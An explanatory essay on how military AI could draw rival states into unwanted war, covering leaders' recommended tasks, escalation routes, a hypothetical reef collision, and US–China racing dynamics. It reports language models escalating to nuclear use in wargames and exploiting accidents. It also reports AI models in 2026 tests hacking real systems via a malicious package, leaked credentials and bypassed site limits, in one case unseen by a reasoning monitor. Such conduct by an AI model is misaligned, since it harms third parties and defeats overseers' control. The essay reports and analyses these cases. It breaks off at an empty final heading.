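# What national leaders should do about military AI risks between rival states

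## What are national leaders asked to do about military AI?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from sorting intelligence to guiding weapons. The United States, China, Russia and several smaller states are deploying it, and many former officials, strategists and technologists fear that it could draw rivals into a war, or widen an existing one, without any of them choosing it. They address much of their advice to presidents and prime ministers personally, urging them to talk to their rivals, keep people in charge of the use of force, check their own armed forces and limit the spread of the most dangerous systems. The best-known list of such recommendations dates from 2021.

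### What armed forces use AI for

Much military AI does not itself use force. Decision-support systems, for instance, are software that gives commanders assessments, target suggestions or courses of action. One example from intelligence analysis is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on AI and nuclear ethics, describes national-security staffs using AI more broadly, to analyze large volumes of intelligence, predict an adversary's actions and recommend responses.

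The war in Ukraine provides examples of both target suggestion and planning. Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, describe AI that identifies potential targets there and models that help Ukraine predict where to strike. They say these systems played a large part in Ukraine's destruction of Russian tanks and aircraft.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto radar transmitters it detects, is an old and fairly simple example. An uncrewed weapon is not necessarily autonomous. Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024) credits Ukraine's "Sea Baby" naval drones with disrupting Russian operations in the Black Sea, but such a craft is autonomous only if its software, rather than a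 remote operator, selects its targets.

*AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* gives examples of AI-assisted cyberattacks by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Even crude tools can do a lot of damage. Schmidt (2022), in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, points out that Russia's 2017 NotPetya attack used only basic automation and cost the world billions of dollars. He also warns that the technical lines between reconnaissance, targeting and lethal autonomous action may be easy to cross. Software that suggests a target to an officer can become part of an autonomous weapon if someone removes the need for the officer's approval.

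### The six tasks in "The Age of AI"

The 2021 list comes from *The Age of AI*, a book Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its chapter on security gives leaders six tasks. *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, by Gardels, quotes much of the wording.

1. Talk regularly. Leaders of rival states should be ready to "speak with one another regularly", and to do so before a crisis. Washington and its allies should meanwhile settle which interests and values they hold in common.
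2. Give new attention to the unsolved questions of nuclear strategy. One of these is how to make a nuclear threat believable when carrying it out might be suicidal. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible precisely because humans have less control over them. A state could then gain bargaining power by making its arsenal harder to stop.
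3. Define doctrines and limits. The leading cyber and AI powers should work out their own and look for the points where these correspond with a rival's, so that each side understands the other's intentions and red lines.
4. Review nuclear systems at home. Each nuclear-armed state should examine its own command and warning systems for ways in which someone could misuse or hack them, or set them off by mistake. People in the field call this a fail-safe review, and the idea is older than the book: according to the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail safe meeting summaries and related documents*, the former US senator Sam Nunn proposed it in March 2020.
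5. Lengthen decision time, meaning the time leaders have between a warning and the moment by which they must act. Rivals should agree on a mechanism that keeps irrevocable decisions "at a pace conducive to human thought and deliberation", with human beings finally responsible for the use of advanced weapons.
6. Limit proliferation. The major AI powers should take up the question of a "systematic nonproliferation effort backed by diplomacy and the threat of force", aimed at those who want the technology for unacceptably destructive purposes.

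The list rests on the claim that rival states cannot reliably judge each other's strength in AI. As Gardels summarises it, Washington and Moscow had direct contact at the top during the Cold War and a reliable count of each other's warheads and launchers, so they could form a rough idea of the balance between them. AI and cyber weapons cannot be counted this way, so each side guesses and prepares for the worst. Schmidt adds that a state may not know exactly how powerful its own AI weapon is or what it will do in a given situation, so leaders could not remove the uncertainty just by exchanging figures. He would have first talks with China or Russia aim only for a common vocabulary and a general idea of what the other side is doing.

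Only some of these tasks need a rival's consent. A president can order a review of nuclear systems or write down a doctrine unilaterally, but pauses in a crisis and any serious limit on proliferation need a rival's agreement.

The three men want competition in military AI to continue within limits that each side can check. Gizmodo, a technology news site, quotes a passage in which they argue that if the United States and its allies recoiled from these capabilities, the world would be less balanced and no more peaceful. In a review of *The Age of AI* for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Sutherlin (2023) notes the book's demand that governments, universities and companies establish limits, and asks "How?" The complaint is fair, because the list names goals but leaves the procedure open for most of them.

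### What Kissinger and Allison added

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison proposed that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping talk privately about AI around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. They wanted each leader to explain how he personally assessed the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic applications, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. The two leaders would then appoint an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, modelled on Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials talk but cannot commit their governments. Biden and Xi met in California that November, and leaders of the two countries took up AI again at later summits.

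Kissinger and Allison also wanted the US president and Congress to set up a national commission that would propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a new model. Each company that trains such models would study the geopolitical consequences of its own work. In the longer run, formal negotiations would produce an international framework and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

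Kissinger and Allison begin their argument from the Cold War with a failed 1946 proposal by the United States for an international authority to own all atomic weapons, including its own. The Soviet Union refused, and three years later it had a bomb. Kissinger and Allison conclude that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They therefore expect little from Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development or from proposals for a global governing body, since each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty.

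Narrower agreements did work, in their account. While both superpowers were still chasing superiority, they agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere. Their arsenals then grew until neither could attack without suffering retaliation. By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US intelligence estimated that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. Treaties on missile defences and launchers followed in the 1970s, along with a shared effort to keep other states from getting the bomb. From this history, they draw the lesson that bitter rivals can find some common interests, and that the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, have little time to look for them.

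In May 2023, Kissinger also compared relations between the United States and China to the years before the First World War, when neither side had much room for concession and any disturbance could bring catastrophe (Fortune, 2023). That comparison is a reason for leaders to apply the methods of the Cold War soon.

### Why the tasks go to heads of government

Some of these decisions already belong to the leader. Schmidt urges Washington to publicly affirm its existing policy that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and in the United States that authority rests with the president. When machines speed up a crisis, the president has less time to decide. A general can improve the warning system, but only the president can decide how much uncertainty is tolerable before a launch.

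Leaders also have to manage agencies that want different things. An air force may want faster targeting, while diplomats want restraint and a commerce ministry wants exports. A leader can direct several agencies at once, as Biden did in his executive order of October 2023. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) describes the order as having the commerce, defence and intelligence agencies coordinate on reporting requirements for models and computing power that pose security risks. Such an order may not long outlast the presidency of the person who issued it. Donald Trump revoked this one when he returned to office in January 2025.

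Only a government's top leaders can make a promise that a rival has reason to take seriously. In 1973 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war that bound their states in a way a defence ministry could not have. According to an explanation of the text held by CVCE (2003), a research centre on European history, the agreement's fourth article required the two powers to consult each other whenever a nuclear confrontation threatened, including one that began elsewhere in the world.

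Leaders have less control over two other groups, technology companies and weaker nuclear-armed states. According to a review in American Diplomacy (2025), *Genesis*, a 2024 book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, treats large technology firms as the de facto architects of AI, with influence that often exceeds the capabilities of individual governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that automated launch decisions might appeal to a nuclear-armed state that is losing ground, and cites the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. An agreement between the United States and China would not by itself remove that temptation for other states.

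### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Nearly all of this advice draws on nuclear history, but opinions differ on how far the comparison holds. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes furthest, calling nuclear weapons policy a "satisfactory template" for AI arms control. Kissinger and Allison thought the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were at least as significant as the similarities. They stressed that private companies lead AI development, that AI is digital and so hard to count or observe, and that it advances too fast for negotiations that take decades.

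Critics make the same points more forcefully and add others. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects their objections in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, while nuclear weapons have only military uses. States agree much less about the dangers of AI than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. There is also only one history to study, so nobody can show that arms control kept the peace, rather than luck or something else.

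Hatz replies that much of the comparison's value does not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being closely alike. Nuclear history gives analysts a vocabulary for deterrence and stability and examples of schemes that fail, and it lets them discuss bold proposals. She also draws a warning for leaders from Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews. They argue that Moscow rejected the 1946 plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, they say, became possible only once both superpowers felt vulnerable and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader could see an American proposal to freeze AI capabilities much as Moscow saw the 1946 plan.

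Her conclusion that the comparison is useful should be discounted somewhat. She included only works that set out to draw AI lessons from nuclear history, so most of their authors already thought this was worth doing.

The objections also matter more for some of the six tasks than for others. Nobody can count software, which is a serious obstacle to agreed limits, and verification, or checking that another state is keeping a commitment, remains the hardest part of any AI agreement. Private development and easy copying weaken non-proliferation. As Schmidt notes, training a sophisticated system takes great computing power, but running a copy generally does not. Neither difficulty stops two leaders from talking or a state from reviewing its nuclear command systems, which are government property and to which the nuclear record applies directly. On this reading, the comparison is strongest for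 tasks that concern nuclear weapons themselves and weakest for those that concern AI in general.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises a different objection, that warnings about AI and nuclear risk generally rest on strongly negative assumptions about how uncertainty will shape weapons and doctrine, and that other assumptions lead to calmer conclusions. This is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of disaster, but a weaker reason to reject modest precautions such as regular talks, which make sense under either set of assumptions.

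### Schmidt's commercial interests

Schmidt helped write the 2021 list and much of what followed it, and he has money at stake. In July 2025 Ukraine signed an agreement on drone production with Swift Beat, a company he led. He had earlier chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government panel. According to Gizmodo, the panel's report recommended strengthening ties between the military and private industry and resisting calls for a global ban on AI weapons. Huttenlocher has sat on the board of Amazon, which Kissinger and Allison name as one of the companies leading AI development.

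Russia Matters reports that in a Harvard discussion in November 2024, Schmidt and Allison called for international agreements to ban weapons that make their own decisions, but also urged nations to rebuild their defences around autonomous systems. These positions can be reconciled if a person approves each use of force, but a seller of drones profits from the second recommendation even if governments never adopt the first.

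An interest like this is a reason to check whether people who don't share it support the same tasks, and for several tasks they do. Nunn proposed fail-safe reviews before the book appeared, and the US–Soviet duty to consult in a crisis is half a century old. Longer decision time and human control would, if anything, restrict the products a drone company sells. Advice to buy more autonomous systems deserves more suspicion, and limits on proliferation perhaps do too, because they could shut out new suppliers as well as new owners.

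## How could military AI push rivals into a war neither wants?

Conflicts sometimes grow because one side's act has effects its leaders did not intend, or because the other side misreads it. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, and it is much older than AI. The fear is that military AI will produce more of these acts and leave less time to explain them. Whether that fear is well founded depends on how a machine's action could lead to war. Some of the evidence comes from real incidents and from games between language models, but much of it is reasoning about incentives.

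### Five ways a crisis could grow

The most familiar worry is speed. One navy might let its drones fire without human approval because people react too slowly. Its rival, now facing weapons that react in seconds, might give its own drones the same permission. In the next clash, the two sides could exchange several rounds of fire before either capital learns that the first shot was a mistake. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Chinese scholars call the point where combat outruns human control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans speak of "hyperwar". Commanders might reluctantly hand over control for fear of losing to a faster enemy. The report adds that such fighting would be hard to end, and that decision-support systems could put planning staffs under the same pressure.

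A second route begins when an AI system makes an error or does something its commander did not intend. The rival sees only the act, assumes it was ordered, and responds in kind. The first side knows it gave no order, so the response looks unprovoked. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of an AI system on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back, or recommends doing so.

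Military AI could push rivals into an unwanted war without malfunctioning. As CNAS points out, soldiers can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous system follows its programming even where the rules no longer make sense. A commander who deploys such a system partly decides how to act in a crisis before seeing it. CNAS wrote that no AI system could understand guidance as broad as that instruction. Today's language models can interpret it fluently, but they can still misjudge what it permits, as several incidents in 2026 showed.

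Intelligence and cyber operations could also do harm by making a rival fear for its nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed state feels fairly safe if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate, and it protects many of them by hiding them in submarines or on trucks. Suppose its rival uses AI to search satellite images for the trucks or to break into military networks, and the state finds an intruder in a network that carries launch orders. It cannot tell whether the intruder came to read messages or to block them. In the next crisis, it might disperse its missiles early or let commanders launch sooner, and the rival might mistake this for preparation to attack. The state could react this way even if the search for its weapons would fail, as long as it believes the search might work. But the argument is weaker than it first looks, because an attacker would have to find nearly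 all the hidden weapons at the same moment, which is far harder than finding one.

Similar systems on both sides could also react to each other. If each side's warning software raises its alert level when the other side's forces become more active, one exercise can set off a series of increases without anyone making a new decision. Automated trading programs helped cause something similar on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A stock exchange can suspend trading, but rival armed forces have no shared authority that can make both of them stop.

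Lastly, leaders may take more risks when no crew is at stake. A president who would not send forty sailors to a disputed reef might send an uncrewed boat, and the rival might be readier to shoot at it. The president then has to decide whether to answer the loss of a machine with a strike that could kill people. CNAS lists escalatory incidents involving drones in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. But the absence of a crew can also make it easier not to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Uncrewed systems therefore probably make a first incident more likely, though they may also make it less likely to escalate.

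### A collision in disputed waters

These routes can combine. Imagine two nuclear-armed states, A and B, that claim the same reef and patrol it with uncrewed vessels. Both navies allow their vessels to defend themselves if they lose contact with the shore. The events and times below are invented, but the equipment is realistic. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list an American fleet of uncrewed surface vessels as deployed by 2024 and a Chinese uncrewed patrol ship as demonstrated.

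| Minute | What happens | Who could stop it | What that person would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's boat turns across the path of B's. Each navigation program expects the other vessel to give way. They collide, and A's boat loses its radio mast. | A remote operator on either side, with perhaps 20 seconds to act | That nobody is steering the other vessel |
| 1 | B's vessel reports an attack to its headquarters. | B's duty officer | What the video and radar track show, beyond the software's label |
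| 3 | A second vessel from B fires warning shots. A's boat, now out of contact, classifies them as an attack and fires back. | Nobody on the day. The admiral who wrote the boat's rules could have forbidden it to fire while out of contact. | That a collision can cut the radio link and that warning shots may follow |
| 6 | A's decision-support system combines the lost link, the gunfire and a nearby air exercise. It rates a planned attack as likely and recommends jamming B's coastal radars. | A's regional commander | That the collision broke the link, and that B scheduled the exercise weeks ago |
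| 10 | A jams the radars. One of them also feeds B's missile-warning network, and B's generals ask to disperse their mobile nuclear missiles. | B's head of government | Whether A knew what that radar was for |
| 30 | A's satellites show missile launchers leaving their base. Aides wake A's president. | A's president | In what order things happened, and what B means by moving the launchers |

No head of government takes part until minute 10. By then, reports of the latest step are fairly accurate, but reports of the collision are wrong. Stopping at minute 3 would involve the least loss, but that depends on whether an admiral decided months earlier to let the boat fire while out of contact. If it cannot, A loses at most the boat. At minute 30, A's president has to hold back despite advice to act that may be sound, and only B can supply the most important missing fact.

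The example is one-sided because every mistake in it pushes toward war. If one officer waited ten minutes for the video, the escalation would probably stop. Speed matters so much because it leaves no time for that wait.

### What language models did in simulated crises

Researchers can use language models to simulate a crisis many times, and armed forces are already trying the models out as advisers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama in the United States and ChatBIT in China, both built on a language model from Meta, among the systems that have been demonstrated.

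The first well-known experiments, from 2024, are out of date because they tested models that are now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were strongly affected by the wording of the scenario, and did not adjust properly to different kinds of opponent.

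*AI Arms and Influence*, a paper by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes a longer test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

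At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and the models sometimes planned to exploit them. Gemini, for example, wrote that an accidental escalation had made it look reckless and that it would use this impression to keep its territory. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident replaced the less severe action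 it had chosen. In one of those turns, it had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In open-ended games against the other models, it lost all four and typically went no further than nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and typically went beyond threatening a strategic strike. A ministry that tested the model only in open-ended scenarios would have thought it cautious. Payne concedes that each deadline came with its own storyline, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

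The games between copies of the same model suggest that matching systems are not bound to escalate, and that much depends on how the particular system behaves. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of Gemini reached it on turn 1 and finished on turn 9. But two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, even though one side was slowly losing territory. These were single games with different scenarios, so they cannot rank the models.

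The 95 per cent figure is not a forecast about states, partly because the game's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not count towards the result. The profile of one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some prompts included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Real leaders have advisers, allies and families, and they can leave a crisis unresolved. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that newer models may behave differently.

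A game like this can show how one version of a model reasons under one set of instructions, and how easily a change such as a deadline alters its advice. Such games are useful to a government that wants a model as an adviser, provided it tests the version and prompts its staff will use.

### Do models act outside their instructions?

In a game, a model can choose only from the actions on offer, but in 2026 several models did things to real computer systems that nobody had authorised. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how Claude models, made by the US company Anthropic, broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests.

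On 9 September Anthropic published a closer study, which added a fourth incident to the three it had disclosed in July. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 was meant to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's. The model identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise covered it. A third model stopped after identifying its target as real, but when researchers reran it from earlier points it usually carried on.

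Anthropic at first explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, but later also blamed two faults in the models: "biased reasoning", a tendency to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of the test, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A type of monitor that checks a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

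The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave the same model internet access in a test. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Milder cases came from a wider range of work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of case, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government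 websites* (2026) recounts that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police department's tip form to offer information about a homicide, and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the October cases minimal and considered them much less severe than the hacking incidents, but it still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

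The hacking incidents are most relevant to military cyber operations. An agent that mistakes a real network for part of an exercise, or assumes a system is a permitted target because it has a similar name, could enter a rival's command system without being ordered to. The rival would have no reason to believe it was an accident. Anthropic says the models never pursued goals beyond their task, never tried to hide evidence, and ran without the safeguards that protect its released products. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is less reassuring for armed forces than for ordinary customers, because a military cyber unit would tell a model to carry out cyberattacks and would probably remove any safeguard that blocked hacking.

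The incidents are much weaker evidence about a drone's target recognition or a boat's navigation. That software is often quite different from a general-purpose language model, and it typically fails by misidentifying something in unfamiliar surroundings. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn, for example, that a weapon validated only in temperate Europe may perform badly in the tropics.

### The case that AI can calm crises

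AI could also make an unwanted war less likely. Many wars start partly because the two sides disagree about who would win. CNAS accepts that the shift to software could make an opponent's strength harder to judge, but says that AI that collects and analyses intelligence could instead make military power much more visible, so that leaders foresee the outcome and some conflicts never begin. Better information also helps during a crisis. In the reef example, software that reconstructed both vessels' paths within a minute could have shown B's duty officer that neither had rammed the other.

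Better information does not always benefit both sides. Leaders on both sides gain when satellites show that a rival is not mobilising, for example that no invasion fleet has gathered. But the same satellites can also show one side where the other keeps its missile launchers, which exposes the other's deterrent.

Faster defence has a similar effect, giving leaders more time. A captain whose ship can reliably shoot down incoming missiles has less reason to fire first, and a government that expects its forces to survive a first strike can wait for the facts. The benefit is clearest when the defence protects a ship or a base. A shield over a whole country could worry a rival, who may suspect that it is meant to stop the few missiles the rival would have left after being struck first.

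Machines also do not panic, get tired or want revenge. CNAS suggests that AI systems could in many ways be ideal strategists because they lack human fear and bias. That should help an officer interpreting an unclear radar picture at four in the morning. A lack of fear is less reassuring when national leaders are making the decisions. Payne argues that intense fear underpinned Kennedy and Khrushchev's responses to the Cuban missile crisis, and he found that the AI models he studied mostly discussed nuclear weapons as instruments, with no sign of horror.

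The plainest argument against this risk is that no war is known to have started because an AI system made a mistake or because machines fought faster than leaders could follow. Governments have also contained incidents centred on drones in several disputed areas. This is good evidence that not every accident with an uncrewed system will escalate to war, but poor evidence about forces that neither side has yet used against the other, because people steered most of the drones in those incidents and decided how to respond.

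## What should leaders do when they cannot measure a rival's military AI?

A leader who wants to avoid an unwanted war has to decide how hard to compete with a rival and which promises to believe. During the Cold War, rough counts of missiles helped with both. Nobody has a similar count for military AI, and the proposed ways to get one cover only part of a rival's military AI.

### Why counting worked for missiles and fails for AI

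Missile silos are large enough for satellites to photograph. In the late 1950s, before they had satellite photographs, American analysts wrongly expected the Soviet Union to pull far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build more of its own. By September 1961, the analysts had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers.

Later treaties added inspectors with instruments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, though the two looked the same from outside. They carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation, and any trained expert could repeat the measurement.

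The most important part of an AI weapon is its software, which has no size or shape. A navy with one good target-recognition program can copy it to every boat that has the right computer, and an update can make last month's intelligence wrong. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January, the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered its AI office to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Even a fully accurate intelligence report on the Pentagon's models could therefore be out of date within weeks.

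Stealing a rival's software would not show leaders how well it would perform in war either. Researchers cannot yet read a neural network well enough to agree on what it will do. Its performance also depends on the data it receives and on how well officers and equipment work with it, so two forces with the same program might fight very differently. The Pentagon is still working out how to measure this in its own units, and the same memorandum orders the AI office to create metrics for how much the forces use AI systems and how much the systems affect missions.

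Outsiders also cannot see whether a person is in charge of a weapon, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval and one that fires by itself may differ only in a setting. According to Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, Chinese analysts worry that neither side can easily predict what the other's systems will do in a crisis, because AI is a "black box".

*The Age of AI* asks, in a line Gardels quotes, "At what point does superiority cease to be meaningful in terms of performance?" It also asks how much inferiority would still matter in a crisis in which both sides used everything they had. For nuclear weapons, the rough answer was that a few hundred more warheads changed little once each side could destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. Nobody knows where that point lies for AI, or whether there is one. A program that recognises 99 per cent of ships instead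 of 97 might decide a battle, or it might be useless because the enemy has learned to disguise its ships. A president can still ask anyone who requests money to stay ahead what the lead would allow the country's forces to do that they cannot do now.

### How uncertainty leads to racing

Two governments can end up racing even if both would prefer not to. Suppose each must choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much one of them values each outcome. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

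| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both show restraint, but a leader who doubts the rival may still race. Let *p* be the probability, in the leader's judgement, that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least 2/3. A leader who is 60 per cent sure that the rival will show restraint expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, and so races. If the rival has the same doubts, it races too, and both get 2 instead of 4. Each then sees the other racing and trusts it even less.

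The result changes with the payoffs. If restraining alone is worth 1 instead of 0, restraint is worth 1 + 3*p* and the threshold falls to 1/2. If racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3, with the other payoffs as in the table, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. That is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*, so even a leader who was certain of the rival's restraint would race, because racing would be worth 5 and restraint 4.

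Supporters of mutual restraint usually believe something like the original table. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state that acts alone to secure its AI may weaken its own industry and still face the same dangers from everyone else's. US Vice President JD Vance raised the same fear in 2025 when he asked whether China would pause if the United States did.

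People who mainly want openness tend to assume that caution does less harm, which is the case where the threshold is 1/2. This is plausible for some precautions. For example, a navy that forbids its uncrewed boats to fire when out of contact may lose a few boats, but it probably won't lose a war as a result.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) quotes Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". This fits the case in which racing alone has a payoff of 5. So do the views of some Chinese analysts, who, according to Yuan, expect AI to reward the first mover and let China "overtake on a curve". If they are right, reassurance is useless, and only changing the payoffs would help, for example through penalties that make a solo lead worth less than 4. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects are one attempt to do this.

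Real governments can race a little, see what happens and change course, so restraint is less risky for them than it is in the game. They may also be wrong about their own payoffs, since a lead is worth 5 only if a state can use it before the rival catches up.

### The case for leading first

The January memorandum is the clearest official statement of this position. It says that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". It also tells commanders to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning a system that does not fully do what its users intend. The argument predates this administration. Flournoy (2023), a senior Pentagon official under Barack Obama, argued that the Defense Department had to adopt responsible AI faster or risk losing the military superiority that protects the United States and its allies.

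There is a serious case for trying to stay ahead. China is building these systems anyway, nobody can yet verify a promise to stop, and a country that has fallen behind has little to offer in a negotiation. A country can also talk to its rivals while trying to stay ahead of them. The administration that issued the memorandum proposed a dialogue with China on AI incidents the same year.

A lead is hard to turn into a bargain, because a president who cannot measure it cannot tell when the country is strong enough to negotiate. The lead may also be short. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, written after the leaders met in May 2026, estimates the American lead in frontier models at months rather than years. It adds that US developers have reported rivals copying their models' abilities by training on the models' answers. A lead also frightens the other side. According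 to Yuan, Chinese analysts fear that American AI could find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea, and they expect this to drive a faster arms race. The Cold War treaties followed a long build-up, but the two sides signed them when they were roughly equal.

### The case for mutual restraint

Wagman argues that a pact need not rest on trust, because it would set shared warning signs and brakes that others could enforce. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows how far such a pact could go. Its parties would accept continuous checks on how declared data centres use their chips and switch off any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify.

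*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that companies would keep developing AI even if militaries stopped competing, because it is worth a great deal to the civilian economy. Militaries would also continue if companies agreed to slow down. Military and civilian AI use the same chips and training methods, so a developer could present military work as civilian.

### The case for openness without limits

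A third group wants rivals to share information without accepting limits. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China could reduce some of the dangerous pressure to race just by learning about each other's safety practices. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly defended the proposed dialogue as a move "from opaque to more transparency". Lonergan points out that such arrangements would not restrain either country and include no means of enforcement or verification. They require little of either side and work under any of the three sets of payoffs, but a government determined to race can take part and race anyway.

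### China's official position

China has warned about the risks of military AI while also seeking to develop it faster. Its 2021 position paper on military AI warns of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and damage to the global strategic balance, and asks major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. Its account of the September 2026 summit says that AI "must be kept under human control". But Xi Jinping's report to the 2022 party congress called for faster development of uncrewed, intelligent combat forces, and the current five-year plan calls for China to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development".

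These positions are consistent for a country that believes it is behind. Yuan judges that China has not overtaken the United States in military AI but is closing the gap quickly, and a state that is behind gains if the leading state stops pursuing absolute advantage. American officials can reasonably suspect this motive, and Chinese officials can infer American aims from the word "dominance" in the Pentagon's memorandum. None of these statements sets a limit on either country's forces that the other could check.

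### What could inspectors detect?

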